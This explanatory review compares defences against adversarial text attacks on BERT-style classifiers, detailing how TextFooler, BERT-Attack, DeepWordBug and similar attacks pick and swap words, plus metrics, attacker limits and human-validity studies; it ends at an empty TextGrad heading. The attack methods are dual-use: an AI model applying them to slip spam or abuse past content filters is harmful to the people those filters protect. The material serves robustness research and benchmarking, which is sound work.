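# Comparing defences against adversarial text: what a fair benchmark must control for

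## How an attack on a text classifier becomes a robustness score

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, news subjects, or acceptable and abusive online comments. Many classifiers start from a pre-trained network such as BERT, which Google trained to guess hidden words in a large body of text. Developers then train the network further on labelled examples of the task. Such classifiers do well on ordinary text, but swapping a word for a near-synonym or misspelling one can often change the predicted category, even though a human reader would notice no difference that matters. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example and the procedure for finding it an attack. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) showed that commercial classifiers are vulnerable too. Their attack on film reviews succeeded every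 time against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft.

A defence is any change to how a classifier is trained or run that is intended to prevent attacks from causing errors. Papers usually rank defences by accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after an attack has tried to change each one. This figure describes how one trained classifier performed against one attack under one set of rules, rather than a property of the defence alone, so readers need to know something about what the attack did to interpret it.

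### One sentence under attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which has since become a standard test. One example uses a sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier under attack, called the victim model, was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and was common before BERT. TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The new sentence is just as damning, but the predicted label changed from negative to positive.

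TextFooler works from outside the victim model. It has no access to the network's parameters or training data; it submits a text and receives the predicted label and the confidence scores. Each such request is a query. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a paper on a software library that reimplements sixteen published attacks, divided every attack into four parts: a goal, a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that an edited text must satisfy, and a search method that chooses among the edits. The goal here is any label other than the correct one. (Some attacks aim for one particular wrong label instead.)

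The search begins by finding out which words matter. TextFooler deletes each of the twelve words in turn and queries the model with what remains. The importance of a word w in a text X with correct label Y is the resulting loss of confidence:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the model's confidence in label Y. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then sorts the words by importance and discards function words such as "the" and "from", which leaves eight candidates for replacement in this sentence.

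The transformation step starts with the most important word and collects its fifty nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. The constraints remove any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word or that takes the whole sentence too far from the version before the edit. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors, measures this closeness by the angle between the two sentences' vectors. TextFooler queries the victim model with the remaining candidates. If any of them flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label flips.

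This search is greedy, meaning that it changes each word at most once and never goes back. Eight words with up to fifty alternatives each allow some 46 trillion versions of the sentence, but the greedy search needs at most a few hundred queries. Against the LSTM on this dataset of film-review sentences, Jin and colleagues counted 126 queries per text on average. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking step. When they attacked a BERT classifier on the same dataset, its accuracy was 68.3% with words picked at random and 11.5% with words picked by ranking, with the same share of words changed in both runs. Changing one component of the attack therefore moved the same model's robustness score by almost 57 points.

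An attack succeeds when it reaches its goal and the edited text passes the constraints, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues proposed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). Nobody checks each text by hand, and the software constraints let some bad edits through. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A reader would be unlikely to call the new version favourable, but the score counts the model's changed label as an error.

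### Other attacks in common use

Five more attacks recur in comparisons of defences. They differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and names with other names of the same type. It ranks words for replacement by combining how much the model relies on each word with how far the best available substitute lowers confidence in the correct label.

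*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, which misspells important words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting characters, so that "heart" becomes "herat". Human readers easily correct the error, but a model with a fixed vocabulary may treat the misspelled word as unknown and lose the information it carried. TextBugger combines character edits with word substitution. For each important word, it generates four character-level edits and one nearest-neighbour word ("foolish" can become "fo0lish" or "silly") and keeps whichever damages the model's prediction most. On long documents, it first looks for the important sentences.

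The remaining two attacks use BERT itself to suggest replacements, so that the new word suits its context. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them one at a time, then takes replacements from BERT's predictions for each position. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and replaces it with one BERT predicts, or inserts a new word beside an existing one. Given a sentence praising a film's "many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Both versions fooled the same BERT classifier, and each counts as one success.

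### What the defences change

The oldest defence is to run an attack on the training set and add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels. In a preliminary test by Jin and colleagues, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on film-review sentences from 11.5% to 18.7%. It can also lower accuracy on unmodified texts. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on a small sentiment dataset, replacing the training texts at intervals with fresh TextFooler versions. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unmodified texts fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. MixADA, a later method, is designed to cover more of the possible edits by also training on blends of examples.

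Real attacks are slow to run inside a training loop. Adversarial training on word vectors avoids them by working on the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Training becomes a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y)

Here X is the word vectors of a text, y its label, θ the parameters of the model f, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The inner part searches for the shift δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the loss under that shift. PGD (projected gradient descent) solves the inner part by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulling δ back whenever it exceeds ε. FreeLB and TA-VAT are variants of the same scheme. Its weakness is that a shifted vector usually matches no actual word, so the model is trained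 mostly on inputs that no attacker could type.

DNE and ASCC address this by keeping each shifted word vector during training within the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the vectors for the word and its listed synonyms. The shifts then have some relation to real substitutions, but someone has to supply the synonym sets beforehand.

Randomised ensembles act when the classifier is in use. SAFER makes many copies of an incoming text with randomly chosen synonyms, while RanMASK makes copies with randomly hidden words. Both classify every copy and combine the outputs, so a word chosen by the attacker appears in only some of the copies. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used 100 copies for each short news item and 16 for each long film review.

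Finally, regularisation changes the training objective rather than the texts. Label smoothing replaces the hard targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones; with two classes and a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the target for a positive review is 0.95 positive and 0.05 negative. Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a preset level instead of letting it fall towards zero. Training with a temperature divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number before they become probabilities. Raw scores of 4 and 0 normally become 98% and 2%; after division by 10 they become 60% and 40%, and the predicted class stays the same. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, favour this family of defences because it needs no synonym sets, works with any network architecture and adds little to training time.

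Most of these defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that attacks on them failed. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no edit within a stated set can change the prediction for a given text, but the guarantee doesn't cover other edits. One certification method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce if the attacker used any permitted synonym, then checks whether the label could change anywhere in that range. This method requires knowledge of the network's structure. Another method, randomised smoothing, derives its guarantee from statistics on the classifier's predictions for many randomly altered copies of the text. SAFER and RanMASK both use randomised smoothing. The comparisons considered here test certified defences with the same attacks as the other defences and score them in the same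 way.

### From successes and failures to a score

Suppose an evaluator takes n test texts, the victim model classifies c of them correctly, and the attack turns s of those c into errors. Attacks normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong. The usual measures are calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Better for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | c / n | higher |
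| Accuracy under attack | (c − s) / n | higher |
| Attack success rate | s / c | lower |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy) | lower |
| Mean queries | total queries / number of attacks counted | higher |

The performance drop rate equals the attack success rate if all the figures come from the same texts. If a classifier labels c texts correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeds on s of them, both rates are s/c, since 1 − (c − s)/c = s/c. The rates are equal in Wang and Lin's results because they attacked whole test sets, but they can differ when the figures come from different texts.

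Li and colleagues tested an undefended BERT classifier on AG News, a collection of short news items in four subject categories. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1%. These figures imply an attack success rate of (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5, or 79.8%, but the published rate is 79.6%. The two differ because the team measured clean accuracy on the full test set and accuracy under attack on a sample of 1,000 texts from it. The model still classified 191 of those texts correctly under attack. A success rate of 79.6% means that these 191 were 20.4% of the texts it had classified correctly before the attack, so it must have classified about 936 of the sample correctly. That is 93.6%, slightly below its accuracy on the full set and well within what a random draw can produce. A difference of 0.2 points matters little, but readers who recompute one column from another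 should expect such gaps.

The choice between accuracy under attack and attack success rate can matter more, because the first is a share of all texts and the second is a share of the texts classified correctly before the attack. In the same AG News experiment, augmentation with attacked texts kept 38.6% of texts correct under TextFooler, and RanMASK kept 37.9%. But the attack success rate was lower against RanMASK, at 58.7% compared with 58.9%, because RanMASK had lower clean accuracy (91.7% compared with 94.4%) and so gave the attack fewer correct answers to overturn. The two measures therefore rank the defences in opposite orders, though the margins are tiny.

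Attack success rate and accuracy under attack mean little without clean accuracy beside them. For example, a classifier that answers "positive" to every film review has an attack success rate of zero. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its accuracy under attack is 50%. The best defence that Li and colleagues tested on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, scored lower, at 45.3% under TextFooler.

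Mean queries measures the effort of an attack by how many requests the attacker sends to the model. Its definition also varies. Li and colleagues average the number of times the attacker queries the model, whereas Wang and Lin define it as the number of queries needed for a successful attack. Failed attacks tend to take more queries, because the attacker tries every word before giving up, so including them tends to raise the average.

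### Two benchmarks and one question

These two papers are the main attempts to compare many defences on the same tests, and each also proposes a new defence. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences, including their own variant of FreeLB. Wang and Lin tested eight, including their own version of temperature training, which adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty.

| | Li and colleagues (2021) | Wang and Lin (2025) |
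|---|---|---|
| Datasets | AG News, IMDB | SST2, MR, MRPC, SciTail, SIQA, CSQA |
| Tasks | news topic, sentiment | sentiment, paraphrase, inference, commonsense reasoning |
| Attacks | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack | TextFooler, TextBugger |
| Underlying models | BERT | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, BGE-M3 |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | whole evaluation set |

The underlying model is the pre-trained network to which a defence is applied. The later benchmark is broader, but it does not test every combination of dataset, model and attack. The two commonsense datasets, SIQA and CSQA, are tested only with RoBERTa and TextFooler, and BGE-M3 is tested only on the other four datasets. The two studies share no datasets, and the only defences they share are PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT.

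Where they do overlap, they report different gains from the same defence. With BERT as the underlying model and TextFooler as the attack, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack by 12.5 points, from 19.1% to 31.6%, in Li and colleagues' experiment on AG News. In Wang and Lin's experiment on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it raised accuracy by two points, from 6.6% to 8.6%.

When one defence scores higher than another, or higher than it did elsewhere, something besides the defence could explain the difference. In the case of FreeLB, the texts differ in length and in the number of possible labels. Li and colleagues placed their own limits on the attacker, while Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with the default settings of the TextAttack library. Li and colleagues also took their training settings from the original papers on each defence, whereas Wang and Lin used the defaults of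 the software that Li and colleagues had released. Chance in training and in the choice of test texts may also account for part of the gap.

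## Limits placed on the attacker

An attacker with no limits can defeat any classifier, for example by replacing a favourable film review with an unfavourable one so that the classifier calls it negative. If the attacker may change nothing, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. An evaluator can reach almost any score between these extremes by changing the limits, so a result such as "31.6% under TextFooler" cannot be interpreted unless the limits are reported with it.

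Some limits keep the altered text valid, meaning that its original label is still correct. TextFooler's "surprisingly sappy motorbike" was probably not valid. Other limits describe the attacker's circumstances, such as how many queries they can make and whether their readers will tolerate clumsy prose.

### Four limits in one benchmark

Li and colleagues applied the same four limits to every attack in their benchmark:

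- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The attacker may choose from at most 50 synonyms per word. (Which synonyms the defender may know is a separate choice.)
- The share of changed words may not exceed 0.3 on AG News or 0.1 on IMDB.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

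They took the value of 0.84 from TextFooler's existing settings. To choose the number of synonyms, they ran five attacks on an undefended BERT classifier with synonym lists of different lengths. Accuracy under attack fell as the lists grew, but hardly fell further beyond 50 synonyms. They chose the maximum shares of changed words from similar trials. They capped these shares because some attacks will change every word in a text if necessary, which they considered too much for any defence to resist. The query limit is roughly the most queries a greedy search can need with 50 replacements per word. They therefore based all four values on precedent and the strength of the attacks, without involving human readers.

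For texts of average length, the limits work out as follows.

| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 44 words | 208 words |
| Words the attacker may change | 0.3 × 44 ≈ 13 | 0.1 × 208 ≈ 21 |
| Queries allowed | 50 × 44 = 2,200 | 50 × 208 = 10,400 |

With a share of 0.3 on IMDB, the attacker could have changed 62 words instead of 21, so any difference in robustness between the two datasets reflects the limits on the attacker as well as the texts.

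Some of these limits affect the attacks much more than others. On AG News, TextFooler changes about 9 of 39 words (23%) on average (Chiang and Lee, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, 2022), so a cap of 30% stops only the heavier edits. The query limit is even looser. TextFooler averaged 317 queries against undefended BERT on AG News and 488 on IMDB. The highest average in the benchmark, for TextBugger against SAFER on IMDB, was 2,372, less than a quarter of the allowance. The limit mostly affects attacks that search more widely than greedy ones. Li and colleagues tried two of these and left them out because they were slow and did badly within the allowance.

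### Limits set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older method that keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that the team proposed as a minimum. The wording of the question matters because people asked whether two sentences are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

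The attacks also produced poor grammar. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as a plural word after "a" ("a grates, lanky flick"), which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. People shown a mix of real film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

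The team then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its rules. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping one for the other would preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between the two word vectors from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9 (1 means the vectors point the same way). They then generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't on the same scale as Li and colleagues' 0.84. Finally, they rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

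Ratings for preserved meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp (reviews of businesses) and 4.18 on MR (single sentences from film reviews). People could now spot the altered MR sentences only 58.8% of the time. But the attack now rarely worked. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, including on SNLI and MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The last three columns show the results of removing one rule at a time (an ablation).

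| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

For MNLI, the ablation starts from 14.3% rather than 14.8%. If a classifier labels 86 of 100 MR sentences correctly, then at these success rates about 12 would still be correct after TextFooler and about 77 after TFAdjusted. That difference of about 65 sentences involves no defence, and few defences have produced a gain as large.

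The word threshold accounts for most of the restriction on the attack. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. This is probably because replacing one word in a long review barely changes the vector for the whole text. Li and colleagues' limits have the same weakness. They cap the number of synonyms per word but set no minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, so they rely heavily on sentence similarity.

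### Better search or looser rules

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search method. But TextFooler also had looser rules, requiring a minimum word similarity of 0.5 while GeneticAttack required 0.75. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the rules, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under identical rules on 1,000 MR sentences.

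| Rules | Search method | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better both times, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from its looser rules. (The 91.1% is from a different run than the 86.6% given earlier for the same attack and dataset.) Changing the rules moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search method.

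The genetic search also uses about 40 times as many queries under TextFooler's rules, so the better attack depends on the query limit. MR sentences average about 20 words. Li and colleagues' formula would allow 1,000 queries for a sentence of that length, less than a third of what the genetic search used on average. That limit may be realistic for someone attacking a commercial service that charges for each request or blocks heavy users, but it is unrealistic for someone who has a copy of the model and can query it for hours.

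*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) compared nine word-replacement attacks on the same kind of sentences, under one set of validity rules. The attack that used the fewest queries averaged 42 and succeeded on 39.6% of texts; the one that used the most averaged 976 and succeeded on 93.9%. The attacks also drew their replacements from different sources, so query count does not explain the whole range of success rates. One attack reached 86.9% with 512 queries, while another needed 790 to reach 77.2%. Still, testing a defence only against attacks that stop at 50 queries leaves out much stronger attacks that these rules permit.

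### Do altered texts keep their labels?

All of these rules use software in place of a reader, and Chiang and Lee showed how poor a substitute it can be. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word in the vector space that TextFooler uses, they found an average of only 1.2 synonyms according to WordNet, and only 0.2 that matched the word's sense in its sentence. Most of the words allowed under a cap of 50 "synonyms" are therefore not synonyms. PWWS takes its replacements directly from WordNet but does not distinguish between a word's senses, so "I highly recommend it" can become "I highly urge it". Three quarters of the 26,600 replacements that Chiang and Lee checked had the wrong sense.

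The sentence encoder missed most of these changes in meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in AG News items with random common words, the average similarity to the original stayed above roughly 0.80. The minimum similarity required in attacks is usually around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris had already attacked such encoders directly, swapping in antonyms while keeping the similarity as high as possible.

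Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. This helps explain why TFAdjusted produces ungrammatical text. Its high word-similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word, because their vectors lie closest together, and the checker then fails to reject the ungrammatical ones. One of TFAdjusted's successful attacks only changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduces new grammatical errors at a rate of 0%, but that figure covers only errors that LanguageTool can find.

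WordNet is a strict standard, however, because a replacement can be missing from its lists, or change the meaning somewhat, and still leave a bad review bad. The robustness score depends on the label, and the direct way to check a label is to ask people for it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, taken from three collections of reviews. They ran nine attacks with default settings and also asked participants whether they thought a computer had altered the text.

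| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People choosing between two labels did little better than guessing on BAE's texts. TextFooler's texts were not significantly harder to label than unmodified reviews, although people thought most of them looked altered. BERT-Attack matters most for comparing defences, because it is one of the three attacks in Li and colleagues' benchmark. If BERT-Attack still changes the meaning of texts under that benchmark's limits, some of the "errors" it causes are correct responses to a changed text, and a defence can score higher by ignoring real changes in meaning.

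Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the share of changed words had no effect on whether people gave the right label, but texts with more changes looked more suspicious. On this evidence, capping that share at 0.3 or 0.1 makes an attack weaker and less conspicuous but does little to ensure that people still label the text correctly.

Human studies of the same attack can produce quite different results. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews and asked separate raters to judge the sentiment. The original sentiment survived in 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 82% of BAE's, far above the 55.4% for BAE in the later study. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings for each text, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and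 many IMDB reviews are long enough to make their sentiment clear in several places.

TextFooler fooled their classifier on 99.4% of the reviews. Multiplying by the 93% of cases in which the sentiment stayed intact gives about 92% of reviews on which the attack both worked and preserved the sentiment. That is hard to reconcile with Morris and colleagues' conclusion from TFAdjusted that language models are fairly robust to synonym substitution once the edits preserve meaning and grammar. The results probably differ because TFAdjusted has to preserve the meaning in general, not just the sentiment, so it rejects many edits that would have left the label unchanged. Its low success rates therefore don't measure how often an attack can fool a classifier without changing the correct label.

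Mozes and colleagues also had 43 people attack the classifier by hand, replacing words while watching its confidence change. The participants' success rate was 86% when they could use any words and 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. They needed only 10.9 queries on average. Even under the stricter instructions, just 58% of their successes kept the original sentiment. Telling attackers to preserve the label is evidently not enough, so someone else has to check that they did.

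Roth and colleagues checked whether attacked examples kept their true label, using a small sample of financial news. Their rules included a model that rejected any text likely to contradict the original, yet only 50% of the examples from the strongest word-replacement attack kept their label. For their own attack, which trains a paraphrasing model to fool the classifier, 59% did. They note that there is no standard way to measure this, and that the result depends on the instructions, the dataset and how strict the judges are. Such rates are much more useful for comparing attacks within one study than between studies.

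### Does the attacker care how the text reads?

Researchers disagree about how natural an altered text has to be. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that the real danger comes from examples that nobody can detect. They trained a BERT classifier to distinguish altered texts from normal ones, then restricted the attack to texts that this detector rated more likely normal than altered. The detector caught edits that other rules allowed. Changing "done any better" to "done any best" altered 4.8% of one sentence's words, added no errors that the grammar checker detected, and kept the similarity at 85%, but the detector gave the sentence a 97.6% probability of being adversarial.

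With this extra rule, success rates against BERT on MR fell from 80.4% to 39.8% for TextFooler, from 84.7% to 15.4% for BERT-Attack and from 82.3% to 8.9% for DeepWordBug. TextFooler therefore replaced BERT-Attack as the strongest of the three, by a wide margin. The detector had learned from examples made by these same attacks, so the rule partly penalises them for resembling its training data. Being detectable is also different from being invalid, since a person can read "herat" as "heart" and be sure of the label, while a detector readily flags the misspelling.

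Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue instead that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone trying to get spam or abuse past a filter needs the message to arrive and be understood, and may not care that it looks odd. Morris and colleagues concede a similar case, in which people who download an illegally shared document know that somebody has altered it to evade detection and don't mind as long as they can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a counterexample, a phishing email whose awkward wording would make its target suspicious.

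Limits on the attacker serve two purposes, and separating them resolves much of the dispute. The first is to keep the labels valid, which every evaluation needs because otherwise it counts correct answers as errors. The second is to keep the text fluent and inconspicuous, which matters only if the attack has to get past a reader who would object. An evaluator should say who that reader is. For example, testing a spam filter's defence only against TFAdjusted leaves out the clumsy edits that a spammer would willingly use.

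### Language models as judges

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead. The requirement that attacks preserve meaning has hardly changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which describes attacks on language models used as classifiers, still defines an adversarial text as one that keeps its original meaning. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), GPT-5 rated the equivalence of texts before and after stylistic edits on a scale from −1 to 1. Edits to sentiment averaged 0.887, and edits that added an air of authority averaged 0.717. In *S1-Evo* (2026), three language models judged 400 successfully attacked cases and found that, on average, 96.75% preserved the correct answer.

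That last figure is far higher than most of the human results, but the attacks and tasks are different, and agreement among language models is weak evidence without human labels for comparison. The judges can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models against 15 attacks, and no model family held up against all of them. If an edit misleads the judge in the same way as the victim model, the judge may approve a text whose label has changed or reject one whose label has not.

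*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on a related problem, deciding whether attacks had drawn harmful replies from a chatbot. Compared with 6,442 human-verified labels, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and they overstated how often the attacks succeeded. Deciding whether an edited film review is still favourable is probably easier, but an evaluator who relies on such a judge should first compare it with human labels on a sample from each attack, because error rates in the human studies varied widely between attacks.

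## How many attacks, and which ones

Defences can rank differently under different attacks, even when the attacks are held to the same limits. Li and colleagues applied their four limits to TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, but the best defence on AG News still depended on the attack. Their results cover eleven defences and an undefended BERT. The table shows accuracy under attack for seven of these twelve, with each one's rank among all twelve in brackets.

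| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% (1st) | 55.9% (1st) | 41.8% (7th) |
| RanMASK | 37.9% (3rd) | 45.0% (2nd) | 49.5% (1st) |
| Augmentation with attacked texts | 38.6% (2nd) | 43.3% (3rd) | 42.9% (4th) |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% (8th) | 34.2% (8th) | 45.0% (2nd) |
| FreeLB | 31.6% (7th) | 32.9% (9th) | 43.9% (3rd) |
| ASCC | 28.2% (10th) | 37.0% (5th) | 32.7% (11th) |
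| None | 19.1% (12th) | 23.5% (12th) | 27.2% (12th) |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, lets word vectors shift further during training. It leads by more than ten points under TextFooler and TextBugger, but under BERT-Attack it trails RanMASK by almost eight points and plain FreeLB by two, although the two-point gap could be chance. A paper that tested only BERT-Attack would therefore have reported a different winner from one that tested only TextFooler and TextBugger.

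Li and colleagues chose these three attacks because they performed well against undefended BERT, but that is a poor guide to how they perform against a defence. BERT-Attack was the weakest of the three against undefended BERT and the strongest against FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB++ ranked first under all three attacks, but RanMASK ranked seventh under TextFooler and TextBugger and third under BERT-Attack.

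### Attacks that a defence has trained on

Some defences have an advantage against particular attacks because they were trained on them. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) call an attack "unseen" if the defence was not trained on its examples. They trained DeBERTa classifiers on film-review sentences, and for one classifier they added texts altered by the misspelling attack DeepWordBug. They then ran DeepWordBug and three unseen attacks.

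| Training | Unmodified texts | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| With DeepWordBug texts | 87.1% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Temperature of 200 | 87.6% | 35.2% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.8% |

Augmentation gained 17 points under DeepWordBug but only three to six under the others. PGD, which sees no attacked texts, was 11 points behind augmentation under DeepWordBug and level with it under PWWS. Training at a high temperature also came second under DeepWordBug, then beat augmentation under all three unseen attacks. (For the temperature figures, the attacker first rescaled the model's confidence scores, a precaution that matters with this kind of defence.)

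Robustness can transfer well from one attack to another but poorly in the other direction. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM against DeepWordBug for 20 passes through the data, which raised its accuracy under that attack from 23.5% to 35.1% but under TextFooler only from 2.2% to 4.8%. Training against TextFooler for the same number of passes raised accuracy under DeepWordBug to 40.1%, more than training against DeepWordBug itself did. But it also lowered accuracy on unmodified texts, and under weak attacks this loss outweighed the gain in robustness. Under HotFlip, an early attack that uses the model's gradients, the TextFooler-trained model scored 55.8% and the undefended one 64.6%.

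A comparison should report which attacks each defence was trained on and rank the defences on attacks that none of them trained on. Otherwise, defences that use augmentation have an unfair advantage, because they are tested partly on attacks they saw in training.

### What makes two attacks different

Adding attacks to a benchmark helps only if they expose different weaknesses, and many well-known attacks share most of their parts. Of the sixteen attacks in the TextAttack library's original release, eight rank words by importance and then edit them greedily, and three more use another greedy search. Six take their replacements from the same synonym-oriented word vectors as TextFooler.

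Li and colleagues considered five attacks, all of which use greedy search, and kept three for their benchmark. Two of the three, TextFooler and TextBugger, also share a source of synonyms, while BERT-Attack has its own. Across the twelve AG News entries, the rank correlation between the TextFooler and TextBugger results is 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. BERT-Attack's correlation is 0.42 with TextFooler and 0.23 with TextBugger, so the three attacks behave more like two.

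Recent papers still use attacks that closely resemble one another. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting altered texts, uses TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. These attacks draw replacement words from three different sources, but all four edit words, search greedily and rely on the victim model's confidence scores. The paper leaves out character edits because spell-checkers often catch them, and sentence-level rewriting because it tends to fail or change the meaning.

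The first of these reasons is open to doubt. *DecisionRobust* (2026) compares eight text-editing attacks on a decision model called Jev, using 488 examples that the model got right before any edits. The examples come from four sources, including film reviews and text-message spam. Charmer, a character-editing attack, had the highest success rate on every source, even counting only edits that kept the correct label. If a spell-checker would stop such an attack in practice, the evaluator can put one in front of the classifier and attack the two together.

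An evaluator who wants variety can choose attacks that differ in the size of the edit and in what the attacker can observe. Edits may change characters, words or whole sentences. SCPN, for example, paraphrases the entire text. As *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) notes, the OpenAttack library supports sentence-level attacks of this kind in addition to word and character edits. For access, *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four classes:

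- Gradient-based attacks need the model's parameters, from which they calculate how each change to the input would affect the loss.
- Score-based attacks see the confidence scores. TextFooler and the other common attacks work this way.
- Decision-based attacks, also called label-only or hard-label attacks, see only the predicted label.
- Blind attacks know nothing about the victim model.

Label-only attacks are a useful check because a defence that only distorts the confidence scores won't stop an attack that doesn't use them. A varied set might contain DeepWordBug or Charmer, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, a paraphrasing attack, a label-only attack and a gradient-based one. This covers far more than six greedy synonym attacks would.

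### TextGrad, a gradient-based attack

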